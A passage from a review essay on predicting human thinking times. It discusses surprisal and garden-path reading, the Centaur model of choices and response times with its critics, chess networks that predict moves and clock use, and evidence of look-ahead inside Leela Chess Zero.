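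Weaker players used the extra time more and gained more from it in the second position, because strong players found good moves even in the fastest games. This need not conflict with the earlier finding that strong players' times follow the benefit of searching more closely, because that benefit was measured by how much Stockfish gains from searching, which isn't the same as how much a particular person gains. A strong player may see at once what a weaker player can find only by thinking. Two positions are too few to show how general this is, and people choose which type of game to play, so those in the slower games may also differ in other ways.

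Players can think longer where it helps more and still spend the wrong amount of time overall. Howard compared how much an extra second improved a player's chance of winning, through a better move, with how much it reduced that chance by using up the clock. At the best pace, the two would be equal. In 30-second and 1-minute games, the improvement was only about half the reduction. Howard roughly estimated that players in these games thought about 40% too long. The problem was concentrated among weaker players and in moves made with little time left, while the strongest players showed no detectable error.

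Lichess beeps and changes the colour of the clock when a player's time is running out. After the warning, players moved faster and made larger mistakes, but Howard found that the time they saved was worth more to them than better moves. Weaker players reacted more strongly. A player can therefore spend less time on the same position because they have noticed the clock, even though searching it would help as much as before.

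## Reading times and the Centaur model: predicting time from uncertainty

Russek and colleagues needed a program far stronger than a chess player to estimate how much thinking would help that player. A simpler quantity, a computer model's uncertainty about the next word or about the choice a person will make, predicts a good part of people's response times in reading and in many laboratory tasks. Ordinary language models learn to predict words, while Centaur, a language model trained further on psychology experiments, learns to predict choices. Both are outcome-level models that were not trained on response times, and a forward pass takes the same amount of computation whether the case is easy or hard for a person.

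### Surprisal and reading times

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability, *p*, to every word that could come next. The surprisal of the word that actually comes next is

surprisal = −log₂ *p*,

measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to the words of "The cat chased the moth", and each bit adds 3 milliseconds to reading time.

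| Word | Probability given the earlier words | Surprisal | Added reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/64 | 6 bits | 18 ms |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 bits | 15 ms |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit | 3 ms |
| moth | 1/256 | 8 bits | 24 ms |

If the sentence ended with "mouse" instead, and the model gave that word a probability of 1/4, the last word would add only 6 milliseconds. Because the relationship is logarithmic, a drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should slow a reader by the same 3 milliseconds as a drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000, although the first drop is 500 times larger.

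Psychologists mainly measure reading times with self-paced reading, in which people press a button to reveal each word, and eye tracking, in which a camera records how long they look at each word. In 2013, Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found with both methods that reading time increased roughly linearly with surprisal, across word probabilities that differed by a factor of about a million.

Levy showed in 2008 why surprisal might matter. Suppose a reader is considering two structures for an unfinished sentence and gives one a probability of 15/16 and the other 1/16. The next word is impossible under the first structure and certain under the second, so its probability is 1/16 and its surprisal is 4 bits. The reader must raise the probability of the second structure from 1/16 to 1, a factor of 16, and log₂ 16 is also 4. Surprisal therefore measures how much the reader's beliefs must change,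 whatever procedure changes them. In the strongest form of the theory, which *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) calls a "causal bottleneck", grammar affects difficulty only by changing how predictable the next word is.

### Better predictions of words, worse predictions of time

If reading time depends on how predictable words are, better language models should predict it better. Early studies found that they did, but the trend later reversed. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 13 GPT-Neo and OPT models of different sizes on two sets of reading times. The better a model predicted the next word, the worse its surprisal fitted the times.

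The larger models predicted too little time for names and too much for function words, such as conjunctions. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models memorizing parts of their training text. A model that has memorized a minor politician's biography might give the surname a probability of 1/2 after the first name, or 1 bit. For a reader who has never heard of the politician, the probability might be 1/4,096, or 12 bits. At 3 milliseconds per bit, the model's prediction would be 33 milliseconds too short.

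Rereading produces an extreme version of this mismatch. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) examined people reading the same text twice. When a language model's input included the text from the first reading, its surprisal fell almost to zero and no longer predicted reading times. Standard surprisal, calculated without the first reading, still had a linear effect on reading times.

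Defenders of surprisal theory can argue that reading time depends on the reader's uncertainty, and that large models have become much less uncertain than readers. Newer work suggests that this difference may not be the whole problem. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that models predict reading times best when their predictions resemble those of an n-gram model, which uses only the last few words. It also cites evidence that word frequency alone explains much of the effect of surprisal. People may recognize common words faster, whether or not they predicted them.

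### Garden-path sentences

Garden-path sentences lead readers to the wrong structure. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". The sentence means that a horse fell after someone raced it past the barn. Psychologists measure how much such a sentence slows readers by comparing it with a clear version, "The horse that was raced past the barn fell".

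Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen asked whether surprisal could account for such slowdowns. Their method first estimates how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences, controlling for word length, frequency and position, and then applies that rate to garden-path sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses the same method. The test is demanding because researchers can't adjust the rate to fit the garden-path sentences.

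Suppose "fell" has a surprisal of 4 bits in the clear sentence and 12 in the ambiguous one. At 3 milliseconds per bit, readers should slow down by 24 milliseconds. If they slow down by 150 milliseconds instead, surprisal can explain the slowdown only if "fell" is 50 bits more surprising, or about a quadrillion times less likely, in the ambiguous sentence.

Van Schijndel and Linzen found that language models predicted slowdowns in the right places, but the predicted slowdowns were much smaller than people's. The models also failed to predict which garden-path sentences are harder. People have more trouble with "While the boy washed the dog barked" than with "The student knew the answer was wrong", but *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) reports that the models in a follow-up study tended to predict the opposite.

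In 2024, Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 readers, enough to measure the slowdown for individual sentences. Surprisal from two kinds of language model again greatly underpredicted the slowdowns and got the relative difficulty of different constructions wrong. It also explained only part of the variation in slowdown between sentences of the same kind.

Many researchers attribute the shortfall to repair. They think a reader commits to one structure, discovers that it fails and has to build another, which takes time on top of the delay from an unexpected word. A next-word predictor has no such step. Eye movements support this view. Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner found in 1982 that readers of garden-path sentences often looked back at the ambiguous words. But the shortfall alone shows only that the models' surprisal is not enough to explain the slowdown. Either surprisal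 can't explain garden paths, or language models don't predict words as people do.

Several studies have tried to improve surprisal's predictions of human slowdowns by making the language models' predictions more like people's. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) gave the predictability of grammatical categories its own weight, in case grammar matters more in people's predictions than in language models'. The predicted slowdowns grew but remained much too small. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* tested whether the models underestimate slowdowns because they can keep track of many more possible sentence structures than a person can. Limiting the number of structures didn't make the predicted slowdowns large enough either.

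*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports more success. The researchers trained language models further on garden-path sentences so that the times calculated from surprisal came closer to people's. The models could then account for both garden paths and ordinary reading. This proves that a language model with suitable probabilities can exist, but it is weak evidence that readers have those probabilities, because the researchers fitted the models to the slowdowns. Almost any slowdown corresponds to some probability, as the quadrillion in the example shows. The researchers themselves ask what evidence could refute surprisal theory. People could be asked to continue the example sentence, but no practical number of answers could measure a probability that small.

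Other researchers have kept the idea of changing beliefs but measured the change differently. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* argues that the slowdown depends on how much readers change their beliefs about the grammatical structure alone, whereas Levy's calculation of surprisal also counts beliefs about the words. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* distinguished the easier garden paths from the harder ones using a model without a repair step, though its predicted slowdowns were also far too small. Getting the order of difficulty wrong is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks a repair step. The size of the slowdown is better evidence, especially together with the backward eye movements.

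### From choices to response times

Language models learn from what people write, which is only indirectly related to how people behave in experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further trained on human choices. The researchers rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and trained the model to predict only the participants' responses. For participants left out of training, the typical probability Centaur assigned to the actual response was about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for existing models designed for particular tasks.

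To get from choices to times, Binz and colleagues used Hick's law. In 1952 William Hick found that people's response time to one of *n* equally likely signals rises with the logarithm of *n* + 1, where the extra 1 allows for no signal at all. Ray Hyman extended the law to signals that are not equally likely. As *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains, the time then depends on the entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

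where the sum runs over all the possibilities. Entropy is the average surprisal, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is before anyone knows it. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If one of two options has a 90% chance, the entropy is only 0.47 bits.

Binz and colleagues calculated the entropy of the responses Centaur predicted. For example, in the two choices that illustrate the priority heuristic, 80% of people took the certain 3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. A model that reproduced those percentages would have an entropy of 0.72 bits for the first choice and 0.93 for the second, so the second should take longer. The heuristic predicts the same order, so a longer time on the second choice couldn't show whether people were using it.

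The researchers took nearly 4 million response times from some of the experiments and predicted the logarithm of each time from the logarithm of the entropy. They ran separate regressions with entropies from Centaur, Llama and the task-specific models. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the article, describes a regression of time on entropy without the logarithms. The table gives the share of the variance in response times that each regression explained.

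| Source of the entropy | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Task-specific models | 0.38 | 0.77 |

Centaur did best both times, but its 0.87 includes variance explained by more than entropy. The regressions are mixed-effects, so they let groups of data, such as one person's responses, have their own baselines. The 0.87 is a conditional R², which also counts the variance those baselines explain. Suppose half the times came from a task that typically takes half a second and half from one that typically takes 4 seconds, with a typical variation of about 30% within each. A regression that gave each task its own baseline would explain about 92% of the variance in the logarithms of the times without using entropy. The gap between Centaur and the other models is more informative than the 0.87.

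The gap may also overstate Centaur's advantage. The task-specific models used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices, which it could use to infer how predictable that person was. For six tasks, including one in which people remember strings of digits, the task-specific model's probabilities depended only on which response was correct. Its entropy was therefore the same for easy and hard trials with the same correct response.

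The analysis also departs from Hick's law in two ways. First, Hick's law describes a straight line between time and entropy, whereas a straight line between their logarithms means time is proportional to a power of entropy. Second, the law strictly concerns the information in the signals and the average time, as *The thermodynamics of human reaction times* (2009) points out. With eight possible lights, each with its own key, people are slow because they don't know which light will come on. A model that receives the light as part of its input can be nearly certain which key they will press, so its response entropy would be close to zero.

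### Tests of what Centaur uses

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that entropy contains no information beyond the predicted choice probabilities. On their view, the good fit to response times adds nothing to the good fit to choices. They are right that the fit to response times gives no independent evidence about how Centaur works, but it is evidence about people, whose response times need not have followed the uncertainty of their choices.

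Da Pelo and colleagues also note that Centaur's own running time depends on the hardware, not on how hard a trial is for a person. According to the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Centaur works in almost real time, taking about 30 minutes to simulate a session that takes a person 20, and faster computation could close the gap. A faster computer would shorten the simulation without changing any prediction about people, so comparing the two durations can't support a claim about process.

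Other critics changed Centaur's input to find out what its predictions depend on. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) chose the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Either way, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the task-specific models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of responses, it still did better on two.

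Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate responses. The result with the bare sequence is good evidence that such patterns account for much of its advantage. The misleading instruction to always answer "J" is a weaker test, because Centaur learned to predict what participants do, and the rest of the transcript showed that they didn't always answer "J". Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it uses some information about the task.

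*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise found that Centaur could beat the task-specific models when given no task, and that it did worse than them on some tasks when the history of choices was missing. Binz and colleagues had similarly reported that Centaur only matched the task-specific models in two experiments where it predicted each response separately. Entropy could also track response times through habit, without measuring how hard the decision is, because a person who has pressed the same key ten times in a row is predictable and probably fast.

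The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur simpler tests, which O'Grady (2025) covered in *Science*. It could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could be made to respond with reaction times of 1 millisecond, according to the account quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). The reaction times have little bearing on the entropy analysis, which doesn't use any time Centaur itself produces. The digit result is more informative because Centaur's training included memory experiments of this kind. It predicted people's responses in them better than the alternatives did, but it evidently didn't acquire their memory limit.

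*Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes more broadly that successful prediction is not explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. Binz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, reporting that Centaur predicted people's strategies in economic games with 64% accuracy but those of artificial players with 35%. This shows that Centaur's predictions are specific to people, but not that it uses the same processes people do.

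Binz and colleagues argue more convincingly that Centaur can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, ranked by reliability, had rated them positively. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but support from a more reliable expert.

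They replaced the rule with a weighted average of two scores. The first counts every positive rating as 1, and the second counts them as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least. If the first and fourth experts like product A and the last three like product B, A loses 2 to 3 on the first score but wins 1.125 to 0.875 on the second. The model favours A if the second score has more than 80% of the weight. This model fitted the choices about as well as Centaur and is much easier to understand. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) says that Binz and colleagues have since developed this use of Centaur further.

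This is the same sensible use of a predictor as in the four-in-a-row research, but the comparison used only choices. The original rule had two steps, so it predicted that ties would take longer. The weighted average predicts choices better but doesn't specify the order in which people consider the ratings. Response times could have tested whether people actually took the second step.

### Equal uncertainty, unequal times

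The drift-diffusion model helps explain why uncertainty about a choice predicts how long the choice takes. In the snack example, the entropy of the choice is 1 bit when the ratings are equal, 0.84 bits when they differ by 1 point and 0.06 bits when they differ by 5, and the average decision time falls as the entropy falls. A model trained only on the choices could learn these entropies and rank the decision times correctly, even if it never accumulated evidence.

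But entropy can't distinguish a cautious person from a less cautious one with a stronger drift, who makes the same choices in a quarter of the time. The difference in time comes entirely from how the two people decide. Similarly, in the garden-path example, surprisal accounts for 24 of the 150 milliseconds, and a theory of repair has to explain the other 126. In both cases, the time that uncertainty doesn't predict is better evidence about the process than the time it does.

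Chess can separate uncertainty from the benefit of thinking. Suppose a player can recapture a piece with either rook, and both moves are obviously good. If people choose each rook half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split between two difficult plans. A player who thinks only when it helps should recapture at once but spend time on the plans. A model based on entropy alone would predict the same time for both decisions.

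## Chess networks trained to predict the clock

Researchers have recently trained several networks to predict thinking times, using the times that Lichess records for every move. A network trained this way can use more than uncertainty to make its predictions. These networks resemble Pylyshyn's imagined machine, which prints an answer and a time.

### Allie

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a chess program that imitates how people move, how long they think and when they resign. Allie is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but it processes moves instead of words. It has 355 million weights. Its input is both players' ratings and the time control (each player's starting time and any seconds added per move), followed by the moves so far. It doesn't receive the time left on either clock or the time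 spent on earlier moves.

Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. The activations of its last layer go to three prediction heads. One gives a probability for each move, another gives the thinking time in seconds, and the third predicts the result, from −1 if Black wins to 1 if White wins. The heads are linear, so the predicted time is just a weighted sum of the activations. For each move in the training data, the network's error is

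−ln(probability of the move played) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)².

Suppose Allie gives a 50% chance to the move a person plays, predicts 4 seconds when the person takes 6, and predicts 0.2 when White goes on to win. The three terms are 0.69, 4 and 0.64, which add up to 5.33. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total over all the games. It therefore adjusts the layers below the heads for all three predictions, and information that helps to choose a move can also help to predict the time.

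Allie's time head is separate from its move head. Doubling every weight in the time head would make Allie pause twice as long without changing the probability it gives each move. Pylyshyn's objection to calculating times from an equation therefore applies to Allie too.

Allie's predicted times correlated at 0.697 with people's actual times, or about 49% of the variation. The search model of four-in-a-row had a correlation of 0.351, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Allie's pools moves from different players and time controls. Part of Allie's correlation may come from predicting that moves are slower in 5-minute games than in 3-minute ones. Zhang and colleagues had no earlier system to compare Allie with.

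Allie tended to predict shorter times than people took. The researchers attribute this to the many quick moves, most of which take less than 5 seconds, so a cautious prediction is usually short. For example, suppose the network cannot distinguish ten positions, and people take 2 seconds in nine of them and 22 in the other. Predicting the average, 4 seconds, minimizes the total squared error, but it is 18 seconds too short for the slow move and 2 seconds too long for each quick one.

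Some people who played Allie online complained that it sometimes paused for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. One player found it strange that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, because a person would have worked out the capture on the previous move and played it at once. The players knew they were facing a program, which may have affected their judgement, but people do think on one turn and use the result on the next. To predict the quick capture, a network would have to infer from the earlier moves that the player had already planned it. Difficulty in making this inference could explain the pauses.

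Allie makes each prediction in one forward pass, whether it predicts a thinking time of 1 second or 60. When it pauses before moving, it has already finished computing. The computation increases with the number of moves played but not with the difficulty of the position.

### Using predicted time to control a search

Zhang and colleagues also built a version of Allie that does more computation when it predicts that a person would think longer. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible continuations of the game. In each simulation, the program follows promising moves to a new position, has the network evaluate that position and updates its estimates of the moves that led there. The number of simulations is

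*c* × (predicted thinking time in seconds),

rounded down, where *c* is a constant. The researchers chose *c* so that the average was 50 simulations per move. If the average predicted time were 5 seconds, *c* would be 10. A position with a predicted time of 1 second would then get 10 simulations, and one with a predicted time of 20 seconds would get 200.

The researchers compared this adaptive search with a fixed search of 50 simulations per move, which uses the same amount of computation on average. They also tested Allie without search and Maia, an older set of networks that imitate human moves. The programs played 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. The researchers set each program except Maia to match its opponent's rating, and for Maia they used the network closest to that rating. For each group of opponents, they measured the gap between the program's playing strength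 and the opponents' average rating.

| Program | Average gap (Elo points) | Largest gap | Strength against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie with fixed search | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

Since the two searches use the same amount of computation, the improvement from 80 to 49 must come from how the adaptive version distributes its simulations. This fits Russek and colleagues' finding that people think longer where deeper search helps more. It doesn't show that human thinking times are the best guide for distributing the search, because the researchers didn't test other methods, such as searching more when the network is uncertain about the move. Adaptive search was also no better against the weakest players. Against those rated about 1100, it played at 1196, compared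 with 1180 for the fixed search and 1134 for no search.

Allie predicted 55.9% of people's moves with either search, barely more than the 55.7% it predicted without search. Adaptive search made Allie about as strong as its opponents without making its moves noticeably more like theirs. One might expect a larger improvement in prediction if the adaptive search resembled human thinking.

Allie predicts the time first, and the prediction determines how much a separate program searches, whereas the four-in-a-row model derived its predicted time from the search itself. Allie's deliberation is real in the sense that longer predicted times lead to more computation, but Zhang and colleagues added the search to a network that would predict the same times without it.

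### Adding the clock

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, gave a network the information about time that Allie lacks. They based it on the design of Maia-3, the newest of the Maia networks. The original Maia used nine networks for players of different ratings and predicted a move from the current position alone. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of moves on the test positions used for Allie, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. Maia-3 gives probabilities for all moves in a single forward pass (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026).

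The Maia networks don't predict thinking times or use the clock as an input. Monroe and colleagues removed every position after a player first had less than 30 seconds left, because moves made in a hurry are less predictable. Dziwniel and Lu kept those positions and added three kinds of input: the time control, the time left on both clocks, and how long the players took over the last eight turns. They trained the network on 1.8 billion positions, from 1-minute games to much slower ones.

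The networks' time head predicts a separate distribution of response times for each legal move, with a probability for each one-second interval up to two minutes. It starts from a distribution for the whole position and adjusts it based on the move's starting and ending squares. It can therefore predict a short time for a recapture and a long time for a risky sacrifice in the same position.

To find out how much the clock matters, Dziwniel and Lu trained a second, matching network with all the time inputs set to zero. On about 1.5 million moves from May 2026, the network with the clock was off by an average of 2.33 seconds, and the one without it by 3.45 seconds. The table compares the two networks' average predictions with people's average times, in seconds.

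| Time left, as a share of the starting time | People | Network with clock | Network without clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 20–50% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 5–20% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Less than 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The network without the clock still predicted shorter times when players were short of time. The board must have provided clues, since players often run short late in the game, when few pieces are left. But the network predicted 3.1 seconds where people took 1.2, and a program that paused that long with almost no time left would soon lose on time.

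The remaining time accounts for only part of the improvement from 3.45 to 2.33 seconds, because the matching network also wasn't told whether it was predicting a 1-minute game or a 10-minute one. It probably expected slow games too often, because the three main types of game were equally common in training, while the slowest of them made up only 13% of the test positions. Telling it only the time control might have removed much of the difference. The comparison is good evidence that information about time matters, but we can't tell from it how much each kind of information contributes.

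Dziwniel and Lu also tested how much the time prediction depends on the move. The error of 2.33 seconds is for a head that receives the person's move as input. When they instead averaged the predictions for all legal moves, weighted by each move's probability, the error rose to 2.43 seconds. Suppose a network assigns a 70% chance to a recapture that should take 1 second and a 30% chance to a sacrifice that should take 11. The average is 4 seconds, which is wrong for both moves. The error of 2.43 seconds is the relevant one for predicting the time before seeing the move.

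Removing the adjustments for individual moves raised the error to 3.75 seconds, higher than that of the network without the clock. This increase probably exaggerates the importance of the adjustments, because the head was trained with them and the remaining part never learned to predict times by itself. A head trained without them from the start might do considerably better.

A program that has to imitate a person's pace can choose a move and then look up how long to wait, based partly on that move. This reverses the order in which a person decides, where the thinking leads to the move.

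### Changing the clock without changing the board

People short of time usually face different positions from people with plenty of time, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the clock from that of the board. Dziwniel and Lu therefore took 183,426 positions where a person was short of time, kept the board the same, and replaced the clocks and recent tempo with those of a game with plenty of time. They then sampled moves from the network's probabilities and used Stockfish to count the blunders, or serious mistakes.

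In positions where people had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network blundered on 11.4% when given the real clock and 9.0% when given a clock with plenty of time left. The matching network, which had no clock, blundered on 9.5%. Changing only the time inputs changed the first network's blunder rate, which is strong evidence that its choice of moves depends on them. The match between its blunder rate and people's is weaker evidence, because it could have come from the kinds of positions that arise late in a game.

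A person with two seconds left blunders more because there is less time to think. The network's forward pass has the same number of steps however much time is left. It blunders more when the clock is low because it has learned which moves people play in a hurry and gives those moves a higher probability. It might do this by using less of what it has computed about later moves or by relying on patterns that are common in rushed games, and the blunder rates would look the same in both cases.

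Dziwniel and Lu measured how this intervention changed the moves, but not how it changed the predicted thinking times. An easy extension would be to give the network the same position with many different clocks and measure how strongly the predicted time depends on the clock. Changing the position while keeping the clocks and tempo the same would show how much the board contributes, which is better evidence about whether the network represents anything like deliberation.

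### Other networks that use the clock

*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) uses separate networks to predict moves and thinking times. The time network receives the position, the last 12 moves, the player's rating, the time left on both clocks and the seconds added per move, but not how long earlier moves took. Each of 14 rating groups has its own time network. Johnson started each one from the weights of a network that predicted moves and trained it further to predict times, so what it had learned about moves could help. After that, the two networks were independent, and deleting the move network would not change the predicted times.

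Using the same kinds of filters as Zhang and colleagues, Johnson found that ChessMimic's predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with people's times and an average error of 4.10 seconds. This was worse than Allie's result, even though only ChessMimic had clock information. The two models' test positions came from different years and had different mixes of ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but clock information evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions.

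Johnson suggests two reasons for the gap. First, ChessMimic predicts probabilities for 30 time intervals, and its training put little weight on rare long thinks, whereas Allie's squared error penalizes mistakes on them heavily. Second, each version of ChessMimic learned from players of similar strength, so it couldn't learn how thinking times differ between weak and strong players. Both are plausible, but Johnson didn't train alternative versions to test them. Dziwniel and Lu also predicted time intervals, because they expected this to reduce hedging. The format of a network's predictions may affect their accuracy as much as what the network has learned about thinking.

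ChessMimic's move network responds to the clock much as Dziwniel and Lu's does. When Johnson reduced a player's remaining time from 120 seconds to 1, the most likely move changed in only 16% to 21% of positions. But the average probability of the most likely move fell from 0.55 to 0.47, and worse moves became more likely, which raised the expected loss per move from 0.88 to 1.16 pawns.

Otter takes the clock as an input but doesn't predict thinking times. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) trained it on 117 million games of roughly 8 to 25 minutes. A version given the position, the ratings and the last 20 moves predicted 52.85% of moves correctly, and adding the time control and the clock raised this to 55.23%. The clock therefore helps predict which move a person will choose as well as how long they will take. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes a network that takes the remaining time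 and the delay before the previous move from a written prompt and, unlike Otter, also predicts the next delay, among other things.

Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter predicts too few blunders, partly because only its most likely move is considered. If ten different blunders each have a 2% chance in a position, a person will blunder 20% of the time, but a program that always picks the most likely move never will. Dziwniel and Lu avoided this problem by sampling moves according to their probabilities.

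### What accurate predictions require

Much of the variation in thinking times has little to do with how hard the position is. A player with 3 seconds left can't think for 10, and people have less time for each move in faster games. *An entropic barriers diffusion theory of decision-making in multiple alternative tasks* examines more than a billion decisions from 5-minute games and finds that people also move faster at the beginning and end of a game. A rule that used only the clock and the move number could therefore predict some of the variation.

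Recent tempo adds information about the player. Suppose two people each have 2 minutes left, and one has been taking about 1 second per move while the other has been taking 10. The second person will probably take longer on the next move, whatever the position. Several slow moves in a row also suggest that the game has reached a difficult stage. In both cases, a network can use recent thinking times to predict the next one without modeling what caused them.

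Forced moves are also easy to recognize. A recapture usually happens on the square where the opponent has just taken a piece, and a player in check may have only one legal move. Allie's pauses suggest that it didn't always handle such cases well, although it had the information it needed. Dziwniel and Lu's network can make separate predictions for a recapture and for the alternatives, which should help, but they didn't measure its errors on forced moves alone.

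Thinking times also depend on difficulty. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) analyzed more than 215,000 moves by professional players. Players took longer when they had more time left, when a chess engine had to examine more positions to reach a given depth, and when the best move was only slightly better than the second-best. These three factors were only weakly related, so a network that used only the clock would not capture much of the effect of difficulty.

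Some kinds of difficulty can be detected without much calculation. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), strong blitz players took longest when the best move was about a tenth of a pawn better than the second-best. A network trained to predict moves has to learn which moves look almost equally good, so its time head could predict a long thinking time in such positions without following any line of play. The prediction would then be sensitive to difficulty, but it would mostly measure uncertainty, as Centaur's entropy does.

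### Difficulty that only a deep search reveals

A harder test would use positions whose difficulty isn't visible at first. Russek and colleagues' measure of the benefit of computation approximates this hidden difficulty. Researchers could pair positions that look equally difficult but differ in this benefit. Each pair should have the same time control, remaining time, recent tempo and number of legal moves, and the network should be equally uncertain about the next move in both positions. If the network still predicted longer times where a deep search helps more, and people took longer there too, the clock and simple uncertainty couldn't explain its success.

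Before making such comparisons, researchers need to adjust for differences between types of game. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) does this by comparing each thinking time, on a logarithmic scale, with times from the same time control and the same point in the game, then averaging the results for each position. A high average means that players spent longer on the position than is usual for that time control and stage of the game. One of the paper's checks also subtracts each player's usual thinking time, so that a position doesn't seem difficult just because slow players reached it.

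Even after this matching, a network could rely on visible signs that a deep search is likely to help, such as an exposed king. Pairs of nearly identical positions with different best moves would be more informative. In Russek and colleagues' example, capturing a pawn loses to a rook sacrifice. Moving one of Black's distant pawns might give the king an escape square and make the capture safe, while leaving the king looking almost as exposed.

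People would have to play both positions too, because their times might not differ. A careful player may take as long to confirm that the sacrifice fails as another player takes to discover that it works. Only pairs where people's times clearly differed would be useful. To predict those differences in positions it had not seen in training, the network would need information about the consequences of the capture.

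Even if the network passed this test, we would not know how it obtained that information, but researchers could look for the information in its activations. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that a network trained to play well can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. If a network that predicts thinking times does the same, altering that information should change its predictions.

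## Look-ahead inside chess networks

A network that picks a chess move in a single forward pass might only recognize what good moves tend to look like, or it might use information about the moves that would follow, which researchers call look-ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program whose neural network normally guides a tree search. They switched off the search and studied the network alone, which still has a Lichess rating above 2600. Cruz later extended their experiments.

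Leela learned to predict which moves an earlier version of the program chose after searching, so its training did not involve human play. It is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The score of a move depends only on the final activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the activations for the squares where those moves end.

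### A knight sacrifice

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They removed the puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, since these probably don't require look-ahead. They also removed puzzles that the larger network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

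In one of them, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where Black has to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A rule that only counted pieces would reject the first move because it loses a knight without capturing anything in return. Jenner and colleagues count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one forward pass into another, to test whether Leela uses information about the third move. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They kept only changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network's, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss the difference. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but, at one layer, replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered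 board. If the winning move became much less likely, Leela's choice depended on information in those activations.

In this puzzle, the two boards differed at h6, and patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer. In the middle layers h4 became important, although no piece in the solution reaches h4 until White's second turn. In the late layers the most important square was g6, where the knight is about to move.

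The same pattern held across the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the right move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. At layer 10, patching the third move's square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

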